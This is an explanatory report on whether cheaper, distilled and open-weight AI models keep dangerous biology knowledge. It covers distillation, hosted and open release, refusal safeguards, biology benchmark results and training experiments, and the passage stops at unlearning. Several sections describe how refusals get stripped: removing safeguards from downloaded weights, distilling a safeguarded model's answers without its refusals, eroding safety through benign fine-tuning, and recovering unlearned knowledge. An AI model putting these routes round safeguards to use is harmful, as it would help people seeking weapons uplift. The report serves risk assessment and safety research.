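# Cheaper and Distilled AI Models: What Public Release Gives to People Who Mean Harm

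## What cheaper public models are and how their danger is judged

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. The companies that build the strongest models usually sell several versions, including a flagship for the hardest work and smaller models that cost a fraction as much to use. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish their models, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and alter them. Both practices make capable AI available to far more people. Most of those people want help with code or email, but a few might want help with a weapon. A model that explains microbiology well to a student may explain it just as well to those few.

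The danger of a cheaper public model depends on how much of a flagship model's dangerous knowledge it keeps and how much that knowledge would help someone who means harm. Biological weapons are the main case, because one successful attack could kill a very large number of people and because AI companies have written release rules specifically about them.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the teacher. The name comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), in which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean credited an earlier version of the idea to Rich Caruana and his collaborators. A developer trains a model once and can use enormous computation to do it, but a model in daily use has to answer many users quickly, and every answer takes more computation. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean therefore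 proposed training a large model first, then transferring what it had learned to a small one that is easier to deploy.

A network that reads handwritten digits computes a score for each of the ten digits and converts the scores into probabilities. Ordinary training supplies only the right answer for each image, such as 2. A trained teacher might also give one particular 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and it might reverse those odds for a 2 drawn differently. These ratios show which digits resemble each other, which the right answer alone does not. The student therefore trains to reproduce the teacher's whole set of probabilities, which Hinton and colleagues named "soft targets".

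Probabilities as small as one in a million hardly affect training, though, and the method flattens them first. It divides every score by a number T, the temperature, before the conversion:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score for answer $i$ and $q_i$ is the resulting probability. Suppose the scores for 2, 3 and 7 are 10, 4 and 1, and ignore the other digits. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.01%. At T = 5 they become 68%, 21% and 11%, and the smaller ones are now large enough for the student to learn how the digits resemble one another. The student trains at the same raised temperature and is then used at T = 1. If the developer also has correct labels, a second training goal, usually with much less weight, rewards the student for predicting them.

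On a standard set of digit images, the large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 with ordinary training, but only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets. In a speech recognition experiment, a single distilled network kept more than 80% of the accuracy gain from averaging ten networks, with a tenth of the computation.

In another test, more relevant to safety, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 87% of the 3s in the test, and 98.6% after the researchers adjusted a single setting that had made it answer "3" too rarely. It had learned the digit from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher assigned to images of other digits. Leaving a topic out of the student's examples therefore does not guarantee that the student won't learn it. A model that recognises digits is very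 different from a language model with knowledge of biology, so this result only justifies running the same kind of test on language models.

The same arithmetic applies to a language model, where the possible answers are the possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers now often use a simpler form of distillation, in which the teacher writes answers to a great many questions and the student trains on the text. This does not require access to the teacher's internal scores, so anyone who can buy answers from a model can train on them, with or without the owner's consent.

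### Three routes to the public

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users send it requests over the internet, so the provider can filter requests, watch for abuse and cut a user off. Companies sell their own small models this way. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September 2026, a few weeks after its flagship GPT-6 Astra. Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026) describes Sol as a model for coding and analysis that people do repeatedly, and Luna as one for bulk jobs such as summarising. Anthropic has a similar range, with Opus at the top and Sonnet and Haiku below it. Its *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) calls Sonnet 5.5 a "lower-cost complement" to Opus 5.5.

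An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run in private and alter, because its developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its V4 Pro and also sells hosted access to the model. In October 2026, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a comparison by the website ModelIndex.ai, listed 22 providers of the model. A user banned by one provider can try another or, with enough hardware, run a private copy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of such models, points out that the developer cannot recall the weights after publication. Openness also has benefits, such as letting people use a model without handing their data to a third party. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, according to an International AI Safety Report estimate cited in WNYC's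 *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

The remaining route is unlicensed distillation, in which a developer collects answers from a company's model without permission and trains a student on them. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused rivals of doing this. The developer may then release the student as a hosted model or as open weights. In either case, the student lacks the filters that the teacher's owner runs on its own computers, and the student's developer decides whether to build new ones.

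Providers charge per million tokens, with a higher rate for the text the model writes (output) than for the text a user sends (input). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* announces an upgrade to Sol at the same price, and puts Sol at a fifth of Astra's rates and Luna at a hundredth. In October, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* that Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 costs the same as Luna on requests of up to 100,000 tokens, which is a tenth of what its predecessor cost.

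| Model | Form of access | Input, $ per million tokens | Output, $ per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (flagship, for comparison) | Hosted | 10.00 | 50.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol | Hosted | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 | Hosted | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, from DeepSeek at peak hours | Open weights, also hosted | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, from DeepSeek off-peak | Open weights, also hosted | 0.66 | 1.98 |
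| GPT-6 Luna | Hosted | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, up to 100,000 tokens | Hosted | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Some of the cheap models in this list may be distilled copies of the expensive ones, but the companies often do not disclose it. According to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026), OpenAI has said that it trained Sol and Luna with "similar methods" to Astra, which does not establish whether it used distillation. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training material for Sonnet 5.5 but does not name those models. The entry for the flagship, Opus 5.5, contains the same phrase, so readers cannot use it to determine which model, if any, was distilled from which.

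A model may also be cheap for reasons unrelated to its size. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80% and that of the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, as Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported, while it faced competition from cheap Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI attributed the cuts to years of improvements in how it builds and serves its models. DeepSeek (2026) charges half as much for V4 Pro outside peak hours, though the model is the same. Its new rates of August 2026 raised the price of V4 Pro by as much as 1,100%, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro正式版上线 调用价格大幅上涨* (2026). A price change affects who can afford a model and how heavily they can use it, but it doesn't change the knowledge in the model, so anyone who wants to judge the danger has to test the model itself.

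### Safeguards, capability and uplift

Built-in safeguards are refusals and other limits trained into the model. In one test by Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of harmful coding requests with no other protection around it. Service safeguards are the filters, monitoring and account rules that a provider runs around a hosted model, such as the automated filters Anthropic uses to try to block requests for help with chemical or biological weapons. Downloaded weights keep only the built-in safeguards, and the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, warned in 2024 that people with direct access to the weights can remove those safeguards.

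With data filtering, the developer acts earlier, removing dangerous material from the training data, such as papers on a hazardous line of research. If this succeeds, the model never learns the knowledge that refusals would only hide, so no one can uncover it.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should block, and jailbreak robustness is how well those safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to get past them. Suppose a model refuses all of 100 plainly worded harmful requests, but skilled testers then get it to answer 30 of them. Its robustness is poor despite its perfect refusal rate on the plain wording. Developers look for such gaps themselves. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) mentions multiple weeks of searching for weaknesses in that model's protections.

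Unconstrained capability is what a model can do without safeguards, and it can far exceed what customers see. Experts who assessed GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI without its production safeguards found that it could use previously unknown flaws to break into browsers built to resist attack. The version on sale refuses even to write demonstration attacks of that kind. A criminal with an ordinary account gets that version, so the danger depends on how robust its refusal is. If Astra's weights were public, the experts' finding would be a better guide to the danger.

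Neither measurement shows whether a person would get further with the model than without it. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with a stated alternative, usually the internet alone. If 40% of novices complete a laboratory exercise with a model and 25% complete it with only a search engine, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The uplift would probably be much larger if the comparison group had no internet at all.

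Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond the models and information already available. Suppose ten open-weight models already give those novices the same 15 points. An eleventh of equal strength also gives uplift over the internet, but it adds little marginal risk because anyone who wanted that help could already get it. The first of the ten added a lot. People who argue about open release often use different comparisons, so one side can cite uplift and the other marginal risk without either being wrong about the facts.

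A biological attack requires knowledge, materials, hands-on laboratory skill and the intent to kill. A model's answers help mostly with the knowledge and perhaps somewhat with the skill, so a high score on a biology test is evidence about only one part of the danger.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. Each company defines its own thresholds, and their names have changed over time.

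Anthropic's 2023 scheme used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on laboratory biosafety levels. Their definitions included a form of uplift from the start. ASL-2 covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave little practical help beyond what a search engine could. ASL-3 covered models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, and it required stricter protections.

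Anthropic's current thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1 and CB-2. A model meets CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. CB-2 is the higher threshold and concerns novel weapons, which take rare expertise and judgment to develop. The older label, ASL-3, now names a set of safeguards, and Anthropic writes of deploying a model with "ASL-3 protections" while "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". With this wording, Anthropic commits to the safeguards without claiming that anyone has demonstrated such help in a trial with people. It uses the wording even for Haiku 5.5, its cheapest current model.

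OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. Under the April 2025 version, a model is High in biology if it could meaningfully help people with basic training create known threats, which is close to CB-1. It is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the work without human involvement. High models require safeguards before release, and Critical models also require them during development. OpenAI uses the same two levels for cybersecurity. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as the company's first Critical model in cybersecurity, but that rating does not measure how much Astra could help someone planning a biological attack.

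## Knowledge tests: how much hazardous biology smaller models know

Evaluators can learn a good deal about what a model knows by giving it a benchmark, which here is an exam of a few hundred biology questions. They mark the answers and compare the score with those of other models or human experts. This requires no laboratory or volunteers, and the same exam works for a flagship model and for one that costs a hundredth as much. Benchmarks are the most direct evidence of how much hazardous knowledge a smaller model keeps, though raw scores can overstate or understate it.

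### Two public benchmarks

WMDP-Bio is the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Because a public exam about making weapons would itself teach people about weapons, the benchmark uses proxy questions about knowledge that leads up to, is closely related to or is a component of the dangerous material. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at least two experts from different organisations checked each one, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled information. The full benchmark, which also covers chemistry and cybersecurity, cost more than $200,000 to develop.

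Every question has four possible answers, and the score is the share of questions the model gets right. Some evaluators let the model write its choice. Others take the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this method for the chemistry questions. A model cannot refuse under the second method, because it never writes a reply.

Li and colleagues conclude that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. They note that a model with a high score may still be harmless, because it may be unable to combine separate facts into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. WMDP is therefore more reliable for identifying small models that are safe than those that are dangerous.

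Guessing complicates the comparison between models. Someone who knows nothing still gets about a quarter of four-choice questions right. Suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest. Its expected score $s$ and its real knowledge are then related like this:

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad k = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}$$

Suppose a large model scores 85% and a small one scores 55%. The formula converts these scores to 80% and 40%, so the small model has half of the large one's knowledge, not the roughly two thirds that the raw scores suggest. The correction is rough, since a model that can rule out two of the four answers is not guessing blindly, but it matters most for weak models, which are often the small ones.

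Guessing is much less likely to succeed on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, built to measure practical knowledge of virology. SecureBio counts 322 questions in the test. They cover laboratory work, especially finding out why an experiment has failed, and leave out overtly hazardous material. OpenAI uses a set of 350 questions, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the format. Each question presents a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. The model must select all the true statements and none of the false ones, and it gets no partial credit. A random guess succeeds about 6% of the time with four statements, which allow 16 possible selections, and about once in a thousand tries with ten.

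SecureBio also gave the test to 36 virology experts, who averaged 22.1%. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* quotes the test's creators as saying that the experts had internet access and answered questions in their own areas of expertise. Much of the reason for the low score is the marking, which requires every statement in a question to be judged correctly. On a question with five independent statements, an expert who judges each one correctly 74% of the time gets all five right only about 22% of the time (0.74⁵). A model needs to judge 88% of the statements correctly to reach 54%. The VCT therefore turns a moderate difference in reliability into a large difference in score, so a model with twice an expert's score does not know twice as much virology.

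OpenAI treats a score of about 31%, roughly that of an expert near the 80th percentile, as a warning level. Flagship models score far above it. In April 2026, SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, higher than the score of any expert who had taken the test. The next flagship reached about 54% in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The comparison with humans is imperfect because experts often answered only some of the questions, while the models answered all of them, but the gap is too wide for that to explain much of it.

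### Refusals hide knowledge

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse exam questions. If the evaluator marks refusals as wrong answers, the score can understate the model's knowledge. Suppose a model refuses 30% of the questions and gets 80% of the rest right. Its score is 0.70 × 0.80 = 56%. A model that refuses nothing and answers 60% of the questions correctly would rank above it, although the first model probably has more knowledge.

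Evaluators commonly correct for refusals either by marking only the answered questions, which gives the invented model 80%, or by counting every refusal as correct, which gives it 56% + 30% = 86%. The 80% figure depends on the assumption that the refused questions were no harder than the others. The 86% figure is an upper limit, and under that method a model that refused every question would score 100%.

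OpenAI reports both a raw score and an upper limit for one of its tests, a set of 60 four-choice questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge. GPT-5.4's raw score was 65%, or 83.8% with refusals and evasive answers counted as correct. The difference implies that it refused or evaded about 19% of the questions. On the questions it did answer, it scored about 80%, the level at which OpenAI sets its warning for this test. A reader who saw only the raw score would think the model was well below that level.

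Refusals can distort a score much more than that. On another SecureBio test, which covers laboratory work with human pathogens of particular concern, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused to answer over 90% of the questions. If refusals count as wrong, its score must be below 10%. On the few questions it answered, it did better than the pre-release GPT-5.5, which scored 64.7% and refused almost nothing. Those questions may have been easier or more innocent than the rest, so the result doesn't establish that Opus 4 knew more, but it does mean that the low raw score can't be read as ignorance.

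A company's hosted small model may score lower than an open-weight one because it refuses more questions, even if both contain the same knowledge. Refusals have only a minor effect on the published WMDP scores of open-weight models. Of the four models compared in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of the biology questions and the other three refused none.

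### Small models beside their flagships

The clearest comparison within one model family comes from GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026, a generation before GPT-6. Sol was then the flagship (Astra is now), Terra the mid-range model and Luna the cheapest. OpenAI gave all three models four tests of knowledge that it thinks novices need but lack, and set a warning level for each test based on how human experts performed. It tested updated versions of Sol and Luna in August.

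| Test | Format | Warning level | GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Smaller GPT-5.6 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 questions, select all true statements | 31% | 55.5% | Terra and Luna above the level, below Sol |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 short answers on published lab procedures | 54% | 43.5% | Terra and Luna below Sol |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 four-choice questions | 80% | Below Terra | Terra 84.1% in July, updated Luna 82.97% in August |
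| TroubleshootingBench | 156 short answers on unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | 48.0% | Updated Luna above the level in August |

The updated Luna passed the same three warning levels as the updated Sol and fell short of the same one. OpenAI had already rated all three models High for biological and chemical risk in July, the first time it had given smaller members of a family that rating in any category. It called the decision precautionary and said that laboratory studies with people might change it.

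Models that pass the same levels can still differ in how much they know. On the virology questions, Terra and Luna could have scored anywhere between 31% and Sol's 55.5%. But the results do show that the cheapest model in the family did better than most human virologists on a difficult virology exam, so a model's small size and low price no longer imply that it knows little biology.

Smaller models even outscored larger ones on the tacit-knowledge test. Terra had the highest score of the three in July, and in August OpenAI found that the updated Luna scored higher than the updated Sol. These results don't show that the smaller models know more. With 60 questions and a score near 83%, the margin of error is roughly nine percentage points either way. Refusals also count as correct answers, so a smaller model could have scored higher by refusing more often.

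Anthropic's models show a similar pattern, with a measurable gap between the cheaper Sonnet line and the Opus line. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks models' VCT scores, lists 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025. That is three points below Opus 4.1 (43%), released eight weeks earlier, and eight points below Opus 4.5 (48%), released eight weeks later. All three scores are well above the expert average of 22.1%.

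Anthropic's decisions about its newer models support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes it as the most capable Sonnet so far, but less capable than the company's Opus and Mythos models. Anthropic released its successor, Sonnet 5.5, with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5, and treats both Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities. The CB-1 threshold no longer separates Anthropic's cheap models from its expensive ones, although a classification is a much coarser measure than a score, since two models over the same threshold can still differ widely in capability.

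Open-weight models also score high on WMDP-Bio. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* contains these results for its 1,273 questions, to which the last column applies the correction for guessing:

| Model | WMDP-Bio score | Margin of error | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | ±1.8 | 82% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | ±1.9 | 82% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | ±2.0 | 78% |
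| CWM | 78.1% | ±2.3 | 71% |

Even CWM, a model made for writing code, answers most of the questions correctly. The four models differ in purpose and training as well as size, so the table cannot isolate the effect of size. That requires comparing several sizes of one family, as the Safety Gap study of July 2025 did with the open-weight Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. It found that the dangerous capability blocked by a model's refusals grew with its size.

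General science exams show in more detail how the results of distillation vary with model size. In January 2025 DeepSeek published several small Qwen models that it had trained on the outputs of its much larger R1. A table compiled by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes their scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard four-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The model with 32 billion parameters (weights) scored 62%, and the one with 14 billion scored 48%. After the correction for guessing these become 49% and 31%, so the smaller model's score was more than a third lower. Both scored 74% on MMLU-Pro, a broader exam, so a developer who published only that result would have hidden the effect of shrinking the model.

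Larger models usually know more than smaller ones of the same generation, but a later small model can catch up with an earlier large one. In May 2025 DeepSeek published a student with 8 billion parameters, trained from a newer R1, that scored 61% on GPQA-Diamond. This nearly matched the score of a student four times as large, published four months earlier. GPQA-Diamond does not test hazardous biology, though, and training a student to be good at science in general would not necessarily give it the specialised knowledge that the VCT measures.

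### How quickly cheap models catch up

Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026) gives the newest estimate of the delay. It found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An Epoch estimate from October 2025, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, put the delay at about three months.

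The best open-weight models are often too large for a home computer. Epoch AI separately estimated in August 2025 that models that fit on a single top-end gaming graphics card, costing less than $2,500, matched the best performance available anywhere 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024, and by July 2025 EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from LG, scored 74%. The estimate is more than a year old, so the delay may have changed.

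Small hosted models follow a similar schedule. These are index scores from the data that Epoch AI published with its 2026 estimate:

| Family | Flagship | Smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5: 150.0 | mini: 145.6; nano: 141.0 |
| Claude 4.6, February 2026 | Opus: 155.3 | Sonnet: 152.6 |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | GPT-5.4: 156.1 | mini: 148.7; nano: 146.2 |

Seven months after GPT-5's release, GPT-5.4 mini scored within 1.3 points of it, and GPT-5.4 nano scored slightly higher than the older mini. The uncertainty around each score is several points, so the exact ranking means little. In every family, though, the flagship scores higher than its smaller versions, which score close to a flagship from some months earlier.

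These figures all measure general ability, not knowledge of hazardous biology. If virology scores followed the same schedule as the index, the best open-weight models would have reached GPT-5.5's April 2026 result on the VCT around August, and a gaming computer could run a model of that level between October 2026 and April 2027. Biology could easily take longer, because developers of small models concentrate on what customers pay for, such as code, and some remove dangerous biology from the training data. Planners can reasonably start by assuming a delay of several months, but only a biology test of the model in question can confirm it.

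### Leaked answers, ceilings and practical skill

Anyone can download WMDP's questions and answers, and programs that collect web pages for training data can too. If a model was trained after March 2024, its training data may include them. Its score would then partly reflect memorized answers and overstate how well it handles unpublished questions. Epoch AI also warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so scores may understate how long these models take to match the frontier.

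Leaks do not fully explain the scores. OpenAI and its partner Gryphon Scientific wrote the tacit-knowledge questions privately and never published them. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote down procedures that they had used themselves, and OpenAI had them change several steps of any procedure that came from a publication. Sol scored 48.0% on that test, above the warning level of 36.4%, but it scored below the warning level on ProtocolQA, which uses well-known published procedures. If its scores came mainly from memorised answers, it should have passed the warning level on ProtocolQA and missed it on TroubleshootingBench. The comparison is only suggestive because different experts set the two levels, but it is some evidence that models do more than recite.

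A benchmark also loses its value once most models do well on it. Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b are a tenth of a point apart on WMDP-Bio, far within the margin of error, and the few questions they still miss may be ambiguous or wrongly marked. Two models that both score 86% could differ greatly on harder material. OpenAI suspects that two of its four tests have become too easy to separate models, since Sol and its siblings scored slightly lower on them than the older GPT-5.5. As a test gets too easy, small models appear to close the gap with large ones even if they have not.

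In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyzed biology benchmarks question by question for the research institute RAND. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. Questions that every model gets right or every model gets wrong don't help compare models. The researchers found that many tasks in the benchmarks no longer provide useful information. The tasks that still do are difficult, and recent models have made most of their gains on them, in areas that the researchers consider relevant to real-world risk. A small model's overall score can therefore be close to a flagship's even when the two differ on the questions that matter most. An evaluator who wants to know what a small model has lost should compare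 the two on the hard questions alone.

Even a high score on a written exam does not show that a model can guide someone through laboratory work. Epoch AI notes that even benchmarks designed to capture practical skill leave out much of the complexity of real work. An exam question contains the relevant facts and has a known answer. A novice in a laboratory may not notice which fact is relevant, may describe the problem badly, or may understand the advice but lack the manual skill to follow it. Trials can test the effect of these difficulties directly by giving people a model and measuring what they achieve.

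Exams may also overstate what small models in particular can do. In August OpenAI tested the updated Sol and Luna on breaking into simulated computer networks, which requires planning and carrying out many steps in order. Sol succeeded in 10 of 12 scenarios and Luna in 8 of 13, and Luna failed several that Sol completed. These were cybersecurity tasks, and the difference may not carry over to biology, but two models that pass the same knowledge tests can still differ in how well they use the knowledge. However, OpenAI regards its own results as a lower bound, because better prompting or further training could bring out abilities its testers didn't find. Anyone can do that further training on an open-weight model, so the model could prove more dangerous than a low score at release suggests.

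## Training experiments: what distillation passes on and what filtering removes

Testing a finished model shows what knowledge it contains, but not which part of the training supplied that knowledge or whether the developer could have kept it out. To find out, researchers train their own models, typically two that differ in one respect, such as the choice of teacher or the removal of certain documents, and compare them. These experiments can show whether a distilled student keeps its teacher's refusals along with its knowledge, and whether a developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of an open-weight model that other people will train further.

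### What a student picks up from its teacher

Developers usually judge a student model by how much of its teacher's test score it keeps. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, objects that two models with the same score can still differ in ways the score doesn't measure, including which requests they refuse. Wang cites a study of code-writing models in which accuracy tests missed behavioural discrepancies of up to 62% between students and teachers.

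Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared how two hidden properties pass from teacher to student. One was knowledge, which they added by training teachers on science exam questions. The other was a conditional refusal, which they added by training teachers to refuse any request containing a certain trigger and to behave normally otherwise. The students, small Qwen and Gemma models, trained on either the teacher's answers to 3,000 ordinary questions or 3,000 lists of numbers that the teacher had made up. Neither dataset included the exam questions or examples of the triggered refusal. Some students received only the text, while others also received the teacher's probabilities for each token, as in the original distillation method of Hinton and colleagues.

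Students gained knowledge from their teacher's text alone. On ARC-Challenge, a school science exam, the smallest Qwen student rose from 50.0% to 57.3% after training on its teacher's answers, and to 56.3% after training only on number lists. When the teacher had no exam training, the same student's score fell slightly, so the extra practice doesn't explain the gain. But the Gemma students gained less than a point. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, students gained three to five points on average. This is weak evidence because their scores were still close to the 25% that guessing yields, and the smallest student's gain of 3.5 points was only seven questions. With number lists, a teacher without exam training produced more than half of that gain. Most of the results also come from a single training run.

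Students hardly learned the refusals from text. The teachers refused at least 98.5% of requests containing the trigger, but students trained on text refused 1.7% of them on average, about the same as before distillation (2.2%). Students trained on the teacher's probabilities refused up to 85.5%. Mansurov and colleagues think exam training and refusals pass through text differently because of how often each affects the output. Exam training shifts the teacher's probabilities slightly in many places, so even unrelated text carries a trace of it, while a conditional refusal leaves the text unchanged until the trigger appears.

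Ordinary safety refusals are also conditional, because a model refuses only when a request looks dangerous. If they follow the same pattern, a developer that buys a hosted model's answers to everyday questions would get some of the knowledge behind them and few of the refusals. This remains an inference, because the experiment used an artificial trigger and did not measure hazardous biology. Related evidence comes from chemistry, where Kaunismaa and colleagues reported in January 2026 that an open model trained on a safeguarded model's permitted answers recovered about 40% of a capability gap.

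### Refusals that weaken during harmless-looking training

The obvious remedy is to distil the refusals too. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, because most safety training is in English and refusals are often weaker in other languages. They trained three open-weight models on replies from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful requests in ten languages. They then gave the trained models 3,150 different harmful requests and counted the unsafe answers. On these requests, o1-mini answered 3.1% unsafely.

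| Student | Unsafe answers before | After training on all replies | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

All three students gave more unsafe answers after learning from a safer model. In repeated runs, the changes for Gemma and Qwen were far larger than chance would produce, but the change for Llama was not. Three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe, by 0.9 to 8.4 percentage points. GPT-4o marked the answers slightly more strictly than human checkers did, but that can't explain a change as large as Gemma's.

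The most likely cause is the style of the teacher's replies. About a third were careful discussions of a sensitive subject that stopped short of anything harmful. A student can learn from such replies to engage with the subject without learning where to stop. When the researchers kept only the short, simple refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than they were before distillation, while Gemma still got worse. The students' scores on school mathematics also fell by five to eight points, which suggests that the narrow training made them forget some of their earlier learning, possibly including their original safety training. A company would normally give a student more safety training after distillation, but Zhang and colleagues did not. Their result is therefore a reason to test a student's refusals separately, but weaker evidence that commercial students are unsafe.

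Refusals can weaken even when the questions and answers have nothing to do with harm. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, deliberately weakened two teachers, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, to several different degrees. The teachers answered harmless questions, and copies of the original models trained on the answers. A control student trained on answers from the same teacher before the weakening. The researchers then calculated how much of the teacher's safety loss had reached the student:

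$$\tau = \frac{S_{\text{weakened}} - S_{\text{control}}}{T_{\text{weakened}} - T_{\text{original}}}$$

$S$ and $T$ are the shares of harmful requests that the student and the teacher answer. The most weakened Qwen teacher answered 92%, up from 4%. Its student answered 60%, against 6% for the control student, so τ is 54/88, or 0.61. This means that about three fifths of the teacher's increase passed to the student through harmless text. The Llama students stayed close to normal when their teacher answered up to 45% of harmful requests. When the teacher answered more than 90%, the students picked up 25% to 32% of its increase.

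These figures are rough because there were only 100 test requests. The 95% confidence interval for the Qwen student's 60% runs from about 50% to 69%. Each student also started from the same model as its teacher, and earlier research suggests that this hidden transfer may fail between models with different architectures. The risk is therefore greatest for a developer that trains on text from an altered relative of its own model. That developer could read every training example and find nothing wrong, so it has to test the student.

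### When safety carries over

In both of these experiments, students trained on text that a teacher had written. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer instead, and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next token. The student adjusts its probabilities toward the teacher's, which corrects mistakes the student actually makes. A student that trains only on the teacher's text may never encounter those mistakes, because a safe teacher rarely makes them.

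Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, used this method with SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model with safety built into its original training data. SafeLM's developers had rewritten moderately unsafe web pages as safe explanations and turned the worst into examples of refusal. The main student was SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same size. After distillation, Shang and colleagues trained the models on school mathematics problems, because even harmless later training often weakens refusals. They measured the share of harmful requests each model answered, averaged over four sets of requests.

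| Model | Before mathematics training | After | General ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, after standard safety training | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2, standard safety training only | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| SmolLM2, distilled from SafeLM's text | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| SmolLM2, on-policy distillation from SafeLM | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |

Before the mathematics training, the two distilled students looked equally safe. Afterwards, one answered three times as many harmful requests as the other. A test at release would not have shown this difference. The choice of teacher also mattered. On-policy distillation from a teacher with only standard safety training left the student answering 15.8% of harmful requests.

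The benefit was smaller for students from another model family. Llama-3-8B answered 11.9% of the harmful requests after the mathematics training, compared with 16.7% for a version given only standard safety training. The benefit disappeared when the later training contained a lot of harmful material. The method therefore protects mainly against accidental damage by well-meaning users, and much less against someone trying to remove the refusals. At least one developer already uses a related method. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam learned by on-policy distillation from two teachers, one trained for capability and the other for safety.

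### Unlearning before distillation

A model that refuses to share dangerous knowledge still has it. Unlearning is further training meant to remove that knowledge from a finished model by making it answer badly on one topic and normally on everything else. The model usually then behaves as if it were ignorant, but regains the knowledge after a little more training.

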